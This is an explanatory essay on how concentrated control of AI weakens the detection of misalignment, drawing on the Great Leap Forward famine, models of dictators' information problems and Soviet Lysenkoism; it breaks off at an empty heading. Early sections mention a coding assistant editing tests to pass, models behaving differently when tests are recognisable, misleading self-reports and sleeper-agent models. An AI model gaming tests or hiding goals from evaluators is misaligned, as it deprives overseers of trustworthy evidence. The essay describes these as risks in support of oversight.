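# Lost error correction when power over AI is concentrated

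## How errors in AI get found, and what concentrated power removes

Developers of modern AI train a model on a very large body of data, reward some kinds of output and discourage others, and then examine how it behaves, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Sometimes the resulting system is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals or follows rules other than those its developers intended. For example, a coding assistant asked to make a program pass its tests may edit the tests instead of repairing the program. That case is minor, but researchers worry about misalignment in far more capable systems with access to money, infrastructure or weapons.

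*Concentrated power over AI* means that one actor controls the most capable AI systems and no other institution can effectively check it. The actor may be a government, a company or a small group inside either. The most capable systems are called "frontier AI", a term that includes models developers have not yet released. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes how AI systems could take over a growing share of human work and leave a tiny number of people controlling them without effective oversight. Several companies still compete at the frontier, so the full condition does not exist today.

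Some writers use "misalignment" more broadly. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes systems that picked up goals nobody asked for, systems that have the right goals but lose them in circumstances unlike their training, and systems whose version of a concept such as honesty differs from their makers' version in a way that only matters much later. The essay also counts systems that do exactly what their makers intended, with consequences the makers failed to foresee, and systems that faithfully reflect reckless or selfish makers. These last two kinds don't fit the narrower definition. Outside checks may still matter most where the makers are reckless, since a reckless leader is unlikely to notice his own recklessness.

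*Error correction* takes four steps: someone notices a fault, that person reports it, someone with the authority to act believes the report, and someone fixes the fault, which may mean retraining a model, delaying a release or switching a system off. If any step fails, the fault isn't corrected. Even excellent testers can't get faults fixed if the company's chief executive dismisses their reports.

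### Who can find a fault

A *detection channel* is a person or body able to find and report a fault. The channels for AI see quite different things.

Staff at an AI developer see the most. They know the training data, the unreleased models, the near misses, and who overruled whom, and outsiders can't see when a concern was raised in a meeting and dropped. But the developer pays them, and when it ignores them they can only complain from within or leave, options the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit.

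Independent researchers do not depend on the developer for their salaries, and they far outnumber its in-house team. Because their training differs, they try things that team would not think of. But they can only test systems they can access. AI Futures Project guessed that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when the public hears of it. It proposes that companies give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, similarly objects to a "permissioned frontier", where a scientist who wants to work on the best systems needs the consent of a few people at a few private companies. "Safety is error correction", he writes, and he cites medicine and aviation as fields that became safer in this way.

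Rival developers are the only outsiders who have built comparable systems, so they know where developers take shortcuts. They also stand to gain when a competitor's product turns out to be faulty. But because they use similar methods, they may all miss a fault common to the whole industry, or have little to gain from exposing one that would embarrass them all equally.

Journalists can rarely inspect a model's internals, but they can combine accounts from people at different companies who have never met, and keep those sources anonymous. Publicity also helps with the third step, because a chief executive finds it harder to disbelieve a widely read report.

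Government testers may bring secret knowledge, about weapons design for instance, that a university researcher cannot lawfully hold. They can also compare models from several developers before release, if the developers cooperate or the law obliges them to. Courts and legislatures usually arrive late, sometimes by years, but they can compel an unwilling company to hand over its internal messages and make its executives testify under oath. Legislatures can then change the rules for every developer at once. (Outsiders who get hurt are occasionally a channel too, as in the AI agent break-ins of 2026.)

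### Faults that affect their own detection

All of this would also be useful for bridges or medicines, but misalignment needs outside checks more than most faults do because it can corrupt the evidence about itself. A weld is no stronger when an inspector is present, but an AI model may behave differently when something in its input marks the situation as a test. A good test result then shows little about how the model behaves otherwise.

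Asking the model about its behavior does not solve this problem. Its explanation is a product of the same training that may have gone wrong, and it may be misleading whether or not the model has anything like an intention to mislead. A fault in the model can therefore make both the developer's tests and the model's reports unreliable, although these are the two sources of evidence about the fault that are easiest for the developer to obtain.

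AI Futures Project distinguishes alignment failures that lead a system to prevent people from noticing and fixing them from failures that do not. It argues that a single failure of the first kind could be catastrophic once systems are broadly more capable than their overseers and have wide permissions, and it expects at least a few such failures if development is hurried and largely automated. Its essay compares AI with SpaceX's Starship rocket, which has blown up repeatedly even though its engineers have well-tested physics and detailed simulations. After each explosion, the engineers work out what was wrong with the simulations and try again. AI developers have no comparable laws linking the training process to the goals it produces, and methods for reading goals off a finished model are at an early stage. They may also have no obvious failure, like an explosion, to learn from.

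This claim rests on argument rather than measurement. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites proof-of-concept "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. These demonstrations show that a model can carry a concealed goal, but not how often one would arise by accident.

Outside checks help here partly because some of them do not rely on tests. A user's complaint, an engineer's log of what a system did overnight and a document produced in court all concern behaviour in ordinary use. Tests designed by outsiders are also less likely to resemble the ones the developer trained against.

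### A worked example

Suppose a model has a fault, and five channels each have a 30% chance of finding it within a year. (The figures are invented, for illustration only.) Each channel misses the fault with probability 0.7. If the channels work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 1 − 0.168 ≈ 83%.

One channel alone has 30%. Now let a single actor have a 50% chance of blocking all five at once, say by withdrawing access and threatening anyone who might speak. The figure falls to

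0.5 × 83% ≈ 42%.

Adding more channels that the same actor can block barely helps. Ten channels would find 97% of faults if left alone, but they find only 49% if the actor succeeds in blocking them all in half of cases, and no number of them can find more than 50%. Protecting one of the original five raises the total to about 57%, because that channel still finds 30% of faults when the others are blocked. Over two years, a single channel that nobody can block finds 51% of faults, slightly more than the 49% found by five blockable channels if the block is permanent once in place.

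The calculation assumes that every channel has the same odds, that those odds stay constant, that a channel is either fully blocked or fully open, and that blocking doesn't depend on the kind of fault. The last assumption is optimistic, because an actor has the most reason to suppress the worst news. The calculation also covers only the first of the four steps.

The assumption that does the most work is independence. Suppose instead that half of all faults are invisible to every channel, perhaps because the model behaves well whenever anyone examines it. Let each channel catch 60% of the visible half, so that its overall rate is still 30%. Together the five now find

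0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) ≈ 49%.

Each channel's own record is as good as before, but the group's detection rate has dropped from 83% to 49% without anybody blocking a channel. In the extreme case, all five channels catch the same 30% of faults, so together they catch no more than one would alone. Channels are therefore *independent* only if no single actor can block them all and they do not share the same blind spots. Counting the bodies that nominally oversee a company does not show whether either condition holds.

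### Popper and Harari

The idea of judging institutions by how well they catch mistakes is older than AI. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher of science Karl Popper asked how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than who should rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he valued democracy mainly because it offers a regular, bloodless way to remove such rulers. He did not think the majority was usually right. The same reasoning applies to channels for detecting errors in AI. An outside researcher who can catch some errors that the developer misses is useful, even if the researcher is no cleverer than the developer.

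Popper also thought that authoritarian planners undermine their own plans, because their hostility to public criticism deprives them of feedback on what their policies are doing. He preferred small reforms, one institution at a time, because planners can trace the effects of a small change and reverse it. Yet according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while he was writing he counted at least the early Soviet experiments as cautious, piecemeal reforms, partly out of sympathy with the revolution, and at a time when the wider world did not know the full horrors.

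The historian Yuval Noah Harari more recently called this idea "self-correcting mechanisms" in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks. The blog I'd Rather Be Writing explains it with one of his examples. The US Constitution is openly the work of people and includes a procedure for amending it, whereas a scripture presented as divine gives its readers no way to correct it. According to Wink's (2025) notes on the book, Harari describes dictatorship as a centralised information network and democracy as a distributed one. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* summarises his view that everything in a totalitarian system flows to a centre that cannot process it all, which leads to serious mistakes that no mechanism corrects.

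A capable AI system might relieve a ruler's overload, since it can read far more reports than any ministry, but it would do nothing for the official who is afraid to write an honest one. If the system that sorts the reports is itself at fault, the ruler has a new blind spot. Harari extends this concern to rulers whom AI manipulates.

### The claim and its main rival

Applied to AI, the idea becomes an empirical claim that concentrating power over AI also makes it harder to find out that the AI is misaligned.

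Concentrating power over AI could weaken error correction in several ways. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that merging all Western efforts to build AGI, meaning AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task, would remove rivals and leave fewer actors with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Forethought's report on coups notes that a project run by AI workers also does not need human staff, who might blow the whistle. The same report expects oversight bodies to struggle to detect a loyalty that a company's leader has secretly built into a system, especially if the company's technology is well ahead of theirs. An unwanted goal that arose by accident would presumably be no easier for them to find.

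Secrecy affects the later steps too. AI Futures Project predicts that only a few dozen people would check whether the newest systems are trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. Each outside expert would be a leak risk. A president the company had already let in on the secret would be inclined to see a whistleblower as a traitor. Fear of foreign spies is enough to justify most of this, even if nobody involved has bad intentions.

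The main opposing claim is that a single controller could be more careful. 80,000 Hours says that a sole developer would have no competitive pressure to skimp on safety, and that this pressure is a major reason to expect companies to rush. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay against centralisation, concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate. An AI Futures Project essay describes its author's change of mind on a closely related question, openness. The author used to oppose openness because it would feed a race that the least careful developer would win, but came to think that the race was happening anyway.

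A controller also has a selfish reason to look for misalignment, since a misaligned system might act against whoever relies on it. 80,000 Hours suggests that this risk could deter some people from using AI to seize power.

The replies mostly concern whether the extra care would materialise. A merged Western project might provoke China to speed up, which would renew the pressure to hurry. Regulation could slow a race between companies without eliminating the companies. Competition sometimes improves safety, as when firms scrutinise each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible. Forethought calls the overall question "very unclear", but its tentative best guess is that centralising would be net bad, mostly because it would concentrate power. 80,000 Hours is also unsure whether concentration would reduce or increase the other risks from AI.

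The two claims can both be true, because one concerns how many faults a developer creates and the other how many it finds. In the worked example, which uses invented figures, five free channels leave about 17% of faults undiscovered after a year, and one channel leaves 70%. A sole developer with one channel would therefore have to create fewer than a quarter as many faults to end the year with the same number undiscovered. That is conceivable, particularly because several competing developers would have several sets of systems, each with its own faults. Alternatively, the sole developer could improve its one internal channel until it found nearly three times as many faults, but its leaders would have to hear what the channel found. AI Futures Project doubts that they would, because people in charge are motivated to believe that they have not been taking huge risks. Both sides can accept that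 the controller wants to know about faults. They disagree about whether the knowledge would reach him, and rulers who had already silenced their critics provide evidence on that question.

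## The Great Leap Forward: false reports reaching a ruler

In 1958 Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to multiply China's farm and industrial output within a few years. It led to the deadliest famine on record. Mao had little to gain from the famine, which killed mostly peasants, the people his party relied on for support. He also had a huge number of officials whose work included reporting to him on the harvest. The Leap is therefore a fairly clear example of a ruler who would have benefited from bad news and did not act on it in time.

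Mao had silenced many possible critics just before the Great Leap Forward. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) describes how he invited open criticism of the party, got far more than he expected, and in June 1957 turned on the people who had offered it. By the end of the campaign in 1958, the party had branded nearly half a million people as "rightists" and sent many of them to labour camps or collective farms. Criticising the state's grain purchases was one of the surest ways to be labelled a rightist. In 83 counties whose records give occupations, government officials made up 60% of the victims on average.

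### From harvest claims to famine

By then the state controlled nearly everything that happened to grain. Peasants farmed collectively and ate in communal kitchens. After each autumn harvest the government *procured* grain, meaning that it took a set quantity from each area to feed the cities, to export and to hold in reserve. If it took too much, villagers could not live on private stores of grain or move away, because the government had banned both.

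In 1958 local officials competed to announce record yields, which they called "satellites". One county in Guangxi moved rice plants from many fields into one, then claimed a yield of about 65 tonnes from a single mu (a fifteenth of a hectare). The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, printed hundreds of articles celebrating the records. Mao praised them, partly because they helped him against colleagues who thought the Leap rash. Some of the new farming methods, including very dense planting borrowed from the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, were lowering real yields. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but later statistics put it at about 200 million. Official figures overstated the harvest by 88% for 1958 and 59% for 1959, according to He and Wu.

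An error of that size does not require anyone to tell an enormous lie. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes and four layers of officials each add 10% before passing the figure up. The reports then read 110, 121, 133 and finally

100 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 146 tonnes,

which is 46% too high. To produce an overstatement of 88%, each of the four would have to add about 17%. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when a ministry adds up thousands of reports, but these mistakes all point the same way, so they survive the adding up.

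The damage grows again when the state sets procurement from the reported figure. He and Wu put the state's share of the surplus, the grain left after local needs, at 80 to 90%. Say a village harvests 100 tonnes and needs 75 for food and seed, and the state takes 85% of the rest. If the village reports honestly, the state takes 21 tonnes and leaves 79. If the report exaggerates the harvest by 46%, to 146 tonnes, the state takes 61, nearly three times as much, and leaves 39, about half of what the village needs.

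Officials who had announced record harvests could not report a shortage without revealing that their earlier reports were false. Many instead accused peasants of hiding grain, searched their homes and withheld their rations. The state took 40% more grain in 1959 than in 1957, although the harvest was 13% smaller.

Mao knew about some of the food shortages. In April 1959 he circulated a report that about 25 million people in fifteen provinces had run short of food, and he wrote to rural officials urging them to report honest figures. But the officials had seen people punished for accepting his previous invitation to speak frankly.

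In July party leaders met at Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, had toured the countryside and seen shortages for himself. On 14 July he wrote Mao a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements but criticised its exaggerated claims and fanaticism. Mao distributed copies to the whole meeting, denounced Peng on 23 July, and got the Central Committee to condemn him as the head of an "anti-party clique". Peng and three senior officials who had sided with him lost their posts. In the campaign that followed, the party labelled more than three million party members and officials "right opportunists", and cadres who had begun to scale back the Leap that spring resumed the Leap's policies.

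Meng, Qian and Yared think the other leaders could have cut that autumn's procurement and saved lives if they had believed Peng (*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, 2015). Many of these leaders denied that production had fallen at all. Others said any fall was caused by lax enforcement of collective farming.

Most of the deaths came after Peng's warning. In He and Wu's county data, the death rate was 18 per thousand in 1959, 28 in 1960 and 16 in 1961, compared with 10 to 13 in ordinary years. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, about two years after the inflated claims began and one year after his letter. It let households store and cook their own food again and sent workers back to their villages. In 1961 it shipped large amounts of grain to the countryside and began importing more grain than it exported. The scale of the deaths,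 rather than any official's report, seems to have forced the change. The party still blamed bad weather and corrupt local officials, and played down the numbers.

Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million, which the demographer Ansley Coale published in 1981, twenty years after the famine ended, to the historian Frank Dikötter's 45 million. Judith Banister estimated 30 million. All three tried to count deaths beyond those of normal years, so their totals depend on what death rate they took as normal and how many deaths they thought went unregistered.

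### How much the false reports mattered

Officials' lies, and the centre's belief in them, do not fully explain the famine. Meng and colleagues calculated that procurement from the 1959 harvest left the countryside with about 2,329 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 they consider enough to prevent mass death. A lower estimate, by He and Wu, puts the county average below 165 kilograms of grain per person a year, or roughly 1,600 calories a day. By Meng and colleagues' threshold, even that would have kept most people alive if everyone had received an equal share. But the state left far too little in some places, and, surprisingly, the more productive regions suffered more.

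Meng and colleagues explain this by how planners set procurement quotas. Planners fixed each region's quota in advance, from verified harvest figures that were often two or more years old, and could not easily lower it when a harvest failed. In the economists' example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes. In a normal year region A grows 250 tonnes and region B grows 170. In one year out of five both lose 20%, leaving 200 and 136. The state bases its quotas on average harvests and collects the same amounts every year, 106 tonnes from A and 29 from B. In a bad year A therefore keeps 94 tonnes and goes hungry while B keeps 107, although the country has grown 336 tonnes and needs only 300.

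To test the idea, they estimated how far each province's harvest fell short of what planners would have projected from old figures. Death rates rose with this gap, and they attribute 32 to 43% of famine deaths to it. Political zeal for the Leap explained little. A one-standard-deviation difference in a province's productivity was associated with a rise of 0.50 standard deviations in famine mortality, compared with 0.02 for their combined index of zeal.

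Dishonest reporting was also a reason for the rigid quotas. Local officials had long under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villages or themselves, and over-reported them to win promotion. A government that expects lies in both directions has some reason to set quotas in advance and ignore current reports. Officials then have less to gain by lying, but a truthful report of a failed harvest does not lower the quota.

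To examine fear more directly, He and Wu compared about 1,400 counties by how many people the party had purged in 1957 and 1958. In a heavily purged county (226 victims, the 75th percentile), excessive grain extraction was 11 percentage points more likely than in a lightly purged one (55 victims, the 25th percentile), and famine mortality was about 8% higher. Heavily purged counties were also more likely to announce record yields in the *People's Daily*. Two earlier campaigns of repression, which had nothing to do with grain policy, did not predict any of these outcomes.

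They then compared counties on either side of the civil war front line between Communist and Nationalist territory. Counties just south of the line, which the party took later, had more purge victims and more deaths in 1960. Doubling the number of victims is associated with roughly 4% higher mortality in the national comparison but 39% near the old front line, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

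Both studies compare some places with others, so neither can measure the effect of a fear that spread to every province at once. Peng's fall probably spread that kind of fear. The small figure for zeal is therefore weak evidence that his purge did little harm.

Officials may have acted from ambition as well as fear. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, reported that provinces run by alternate members of the Central Committee, who could still be promoted to full membership, over-procured by about 3% more than provinces run by full members, and that rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate. These numbers still circulate but are not safe to rely on. The American Political Science Review's editors published an expression of concern, also titled *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023), which warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings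 unreliable and added that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared officials close to the boundary between the two ranks and found a gap in procurement three times as large as the average one. Kung co-wrote the first article, so this result does not independently confirm it.

### Models of the dictator's information problem

The more a ruler can punish people, the less he can trust what they tell him. This is the *dictator's information problem*, and economists have modelled different parts of it.

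Ronald Wintrobe gave it its best-known form, the "dictator's dilemma", in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). He assumes that a ruler produces power from repression and loyalty, and that subjects exchange loyalty for benefits. Everyone has a reason to profess loyalty, and a harsher ruler gives them a stronger one, so repression makes praise more common and less informative at the same time. Some invented figures show how quickly praise loses its value. Suppose 60% of counties have good harvests and always report them, while officials with bad harvests admit it 80% of the time. A good report then means a good harvest with probability

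0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 88%.

If terror reduces the honest admissions to 5%, the probability falls to 61%, barely above the ruler's estimate before he read the report. Wintrobe concludes that dictators cannot stay in power by repression alone. They also overpay the groups they depend on, such as soldiers or party members, so that these people would lose something if the ruler fell. Overpaying officials may well make them loyal, but it is less clear that it makes them candid, since a well-paid official has more to lose by annoying his patron.

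Canice Prendergast's "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993) models how flattery can arise without terror, in ordinary firms. A manager pays a worker to investigate something that nobody can measure objectively, and both form an imperfect impression of the truth. To motivate him, she pays him more when his report agrees with her own impression, because she has nothing else to check it against. But the worker has some idea of what she thinks, so he earns the most by reporting a weighted average of what he found and what he guesses she believes. The better his guess, the more weight he gives it. She can't simply subtract the flattery, because she doesn't know exactly what he guessed.

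The result is a trade-off between effort and honesty. Strong rewards lead subordinates to investigate more but also to conform more. A flat salary removes the reason to do either. This trade-off arises even though nobody in the model is afraid and the manager wants the truth.

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, in "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), explain why a ruler might do without able advisers. In their model, a ruler appoints a vizier, whom an enemy may try to recruit to a plot. A competent vizier is good at judging how serious a threat is, which is useful to the ruler but also helps the vizier tell when he would gain from betrayal. Promises and threats give the ruler only limited protection, because he may break his promises and can punish a traitor only if he survives. Rulers therefore tend to choose mediocre but loyal advisers, and the weakest rulers, who most need good advice,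 have the strongest reason to do so. Mao's choice fits the model only partly, because he gave Peng's ministry to Lin Biao, who praised him lavishly but was also one of his ablest generals. Lin died in 1971 while fleeing the country after an alleged plot against Mao, which is roughly the danger a competent vizier poses in the model.

### Checking growth figures from space

These models give little indication of how large the distortion is in practice. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) estimates it for one kind of report by comparing official economic growth with the amount of light that satellites record at night. Richer places use more light, and a statistics office cannot alter the satellite data. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and uses the Freedom House index to measure democracy, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's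 summary of the same title.

The elasticity of GDP to light is the percentage rise in reported GDP that goes with a 1% rise in light. If all governments reported honestly and economies were otherwise alike, this elasticity should not depend on the political system. Martinez found that it was higher in autocracies, even after allowing for many other differences between countries. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. Over 21 years, that would make an economy look about 15% bigger than it is.

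The satellites were fairly crude, and noise in their readings can distort an elasticity, but it could produce this result only if it differed systematically between autocracies and democracies. The timing also suggests manipulation. A draft of *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) reported a wider gap in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. Similarly, *Nighttime Lights and More* (Wallace, 2014) mentions preliminary evidence that dictatorships report higher GDP per head than democracies that use as much electricity.

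A ruler who orders an exaggeration knows about it, so none of this establishes that the rulers themselves are deceived. But some officials evidently do not trust their own figures. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then a provincial party chief and later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador that local GDP figures were "man-made" and that he instead watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending, which his subordinates had less reason to falsify. People who produce unwelcome numbers can be severely punished. Stalin's government executed the civil servants in charge of the 1937 Soviet census because it disliked the results.

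### Free and partly free presses

Martinez told VOA (2022) that journalists, opposition legislators and freedom of information requests normally act as checks on official statistics, and that autocracies largely lack these checks. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Reporters tell both the government and voters what is happening in remote districts, and voters can punish a government for doing nothing. Sen contrasted India, which has had no famine on that scale since independence, with China, where at the height of the famine the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

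Critics point to cases where people starved under elected governments. Olivier Rubin (2009) examined three of them, Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders can reply that these episodes were much smaller than China's, or that the democracies were young and weak, but each reply narrows his claim. Alex de Waal argued in *Famine Crimes* (1997) that elections and newspapers prevent famine only where the public has already made famine a political scandal. China has had no famine since 1961 under the same party and with no free press, which is a problem for anyone who thinks a free press is necessary to prevent famine. Meng and colleagues think the reason may be that the party imported grain and kept procurement far lower for decades.

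Sen also saw a limit to his own argument. He and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that ordinary hunger and disease kept India's death rate so far above China's that the extra deaths every eight years matched the toll of the whole Chinese famine. India's newspapers covered famine far better than they covered slow deprivation, which never became news on any particular day.

Autocrats may be able to obtain some of this information without giving up control. Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Sonin (2009) model a ruler who cannot watch all his officials. A freer press exposes bad officials, which lets him reward and punish more accurately, but it also tells citizens how bad the government is and makes a revolt easier. A ruler who depends on a productive economy needs competent officials and so tolerates a freer press than one with plenty of oil, who needs them less and has more to lose if he is overthrown.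 In panel data, the economists found that oil wealth is associated with a less free press, especially outside democracies.

The political scientist Peter Lorentzen applied similar reasoning to China. He argues that the government allows investigative reports about local officials but permits less bad news when public discontent is high. It may also let people protest about unpaid wages or seized land, he argues, because such protests reveal which groups are angry and which local governments are corrupt, while it represses protests that link different groups or challenge the regime. Petitions to higher authorities work in a similar way, but for years Beijing held petitions against the local governments they came from, and some of those governments sent people to the capital to intercept the petitioners.

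These arrangements expose a subordinate's faults much better than the ruler's own, and they are weakest when discontent is high, which is often when a policy has gone badly wrong. The Leap was Mao's own policy, so a press allowed to expose county officials might have caught some false yields but could hardly have attacked the campaign that encouraged them. A ruler can also withdraw permission to speak after people have used it, as the critics of 1957 and the officials who watched them learned.

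### Safety reports about AI systems

A report on whether an AI system is safe also passes through several people. An engineer who ran the tests tells a team leader, who tells the head of safety, who briefs the chief executive, who may brief a minister or a president. If each of the first four leaves out a tenth of the concerns that reached them, the last person hears roughly 66% of the original concerns. Nobody has to fear prison for this to happen. The worker in Prendergast's model flatters his manager only to earn a bonus. His flattery depends on the assumption that nobody can measure the right answer objectively, which fits AI safety better than it fits grain, because anyone with access to the granary can weigh the grain.

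A promised release date can also act like China's fixed procurement quotas. A developer may promise the date to investors or a government based on how its last model behaved. If it cannot move the date when a new test goes badly, an accurate test result will do no more good than Peng's letter did. Developers have one advantage over Mao's planners, which is that a suspicious outsider with access to the model can rerun a test, while nobody could recount a harvest after people had eaten it.

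A village that reports 146 tonnes of grain but has only 100 will run short by spring. Some faults in AI systems will be just as obvious, such as those that crash a program or lose a customer's money. But a model with a hidden goal may work profitably for years, and each good month will seem to confirm the safety report. Researchers have no independent measure of a model's goals comparable to Martinez's night lights.

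## Lysenko's biology: a doctrine imposed on science by the state

In 1948 the Soviet government banned genetics and replaced it in universities, schools and research institutes with the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. His advice on dense planting later damaged Chinese harvests. Unlike most of Mao's officials, who kept quiet about what they knew, Soviet geneticists had explained in public for more than a decade what was wrong with Lysenko's claims, and the state punished them for it.

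### Promises of quick harvests

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn, and it needs a long spell of cold before it flowers. A hard frost can kill it. In the late 1920s Lysenko proposed chilling the seeds, then sowing them in spring, a technique he called *vernalization*, and claimed it would greatly increase yields. Chilling does make winter wheat flower sooner. But as Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019) point out in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had already studied the effect without finding that it raised yields.

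Lysenko also believed that plants pass on traits they acquire during their lives, so that chilling one generation would change the next. Geneticists knew that chilling changes how a plant develops but not its genes, so a farmer would have to chill the next year's seed as well. To breed new varieties, they had to cross plants and select among the descendants, which they promised to do in four or five years. Lysenko thought he could "retrain" plants directly and promised results in two or three. His movement came to deny that genes exist. He also denied that plants of the same species compete with each other, which made dense planting look harmless.

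Some biologists abroad still believed in the inheritance of acquired characteristics, and later research on epigenetics found that organisms can sometimes pass on chemical changes that affect how their genes work. The historian Loren Graham concluded in *Lysenko's Ghost* (2016) that this research does not vindicate Lysenko.

Stalin's government had urgent reasons to want Lysenko to be right. About six million people died in the famine of 1932–33, after the state had forced peasants into collective farms and seized their grain, and another famine killed about two million after the Second World War. Lysenko offered a fast, cheap remedy. He was also a peasant's son at a time when the party wanted to replace the old educated class, and Stalin believed in the inheritance of acquired characteristics. In late 1946 Stalin gave him 200 grams of branching wheat seed. Lysenko promised that it would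 yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, though he knew that earlier attempts to grow branching wheat on farms had failed. Ordinary Soviet wheat then yielded 700 to 800 kilograms per hectare, or 2,000 in exceptionally good conditions.

Historians disagree about which of these reasons mattered most. In *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), David Joravsky mainly blamed political bosses who faced a farming crisis and trusted their own sense of what was practical over specialists' tests, and he gave Marxist theory a small part. Graham also found little in Soviet Marxist philosophy that required rejecting genes, and some leading geneticists were committed Marxists. Valery Soyfer, a Soviet biologist who emigrated, put more weight on Lysenko's dishonesty and his powerful patrons in *Lysenko and the Tragedy of Soviet Science* (1994). Nils Roll-Hansen's *The Lysenko Effect* (2005) stresses that scientists took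 Lysenko's early work seriously, and that many supported a policy of judging science by its immediate usefulness, which made him harder to reject later. This helps explain why Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, assisted Lysenko in the early 1930s.

Stalin's edits to the draft of Lysenko's 1948 speech suggest that theory was not decisive in his support for Lysenko. *We can always shoot them later* (Baxter, 2009), a review of Ethan Pollock's archival study of Stalin and Soviet science, describes these edits. Where Lysenko claimed that all science was class-based, Stalin wrote "Ha ha! And what about mathematics?" He cut whole sections that made similar claims but still backed Lysenko.

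### How each check failed

Field trials were the first check to fail. In November 1929 four specialists called vernalization promising and advised thorough testing before farms adopted it, but in 1931 the government ordered farms to adopt it immediately. Lysenko rejected statistics and relied heavily on reports from collective farms, whose managers had good reason to report success. In the mid-1930s the breeder Petr Konstantinov and colleagues published results from several years of controlled trials, which showed almost no average gain. By 1935 farms had learned that the technique took enormous labour and could reduce germination. Lysenko blamed these problems on enemies, and Stalin was ready to believe him.

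The state then used its control of appointments to remove Vavilov as president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences in 1935. In 1937 Lysenko complained that the academy's new leaders were not supporting his work well, and soon afterwards the state shot the president and both his deputies. Between 1936 and 1938 it shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members. Lysenko became president in 1938. The following year he and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained to the prime minister that Vavilov, among other things, was giving the impression that the country persecuted science. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943. Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics.

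It is less clear that the police chose victims for their views on heredity. Joravsky found that the terror also killed supporters of Lysenko, and that its victims did not closely match one side of the scientific dispute. But even fairly random arrests made Lysenko's accusations more dangerous, because anyone he named had reason to fear arrest or death.

Soviet genetics benefited from contact with foreign scientists in the 1920s, when American geneticists worked in the Soviet Union and Soviet ones in the United States and Germany. After the war, this contact became a liability. *President of Stalin's Academy* (Kojevnikov, 1996) describes how the party made an example of two medical researchers in 1947 for an attempt to publish their book in America, which the party treated as trading state secrets. The Academy of Sciences, the country's main scientific body, then set up a "court of honour"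 to punish unpatriotic behaviour. Foreign geneticists were right to call Lysenko's work pseudoscience, but their support made his Soviet critics look disloyal.

Open criticism of Lysenko lasted longest in journals and at meetings. Moscow biologists criticised him in print in November 1947, and in April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the party official who supervised science, joined them. Lysenko then wrote to Stalin to complain about Zhdanov. Kojevnikov thinks the geneticists had almost won before this letter persuaded Stalin to side with Lysenko. Borinskaya and colleagues think Lysenko was certain to win, and they cite a letter of October 1947 in which Stalin had already promised him the party's support.

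About 700 people attended the agricultural academy's session, which opened on 31 July 1948. Lysenko had kept the preparations secret, so most of his critics were absent. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. On the last day Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report, so nobody could safely criticise it. Three of the eight defenders recanted immediately, and the others recanted later, except Joseph Rapoport, whom the party expelled.

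Within weeks the minister of higher education ordered the dismissal of everyone who had "actively fought" Lysenko's doctrine. That autumn universities dismissed 127 teachers, 66 of them professors. Several thousand people eventually lost their jobs, ranks or leading positions. Officials withdrew and destroyed biology textbooks, along with mutant strains that geneticists had bred for experiments. The physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother and the president of the Academy of Sciences, publicly endorsed Lysenko's ideas but wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful." His compromise kept staff losses lower at the Academy than at the universities.

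Some breeders kept using genetics but pretended not to. Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had used it to produce a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat, told the session that his work followed Lysenko's school. This protected him and his wheat, but it also meant that his success with genetics was counted as evidence against it.

### The slow end

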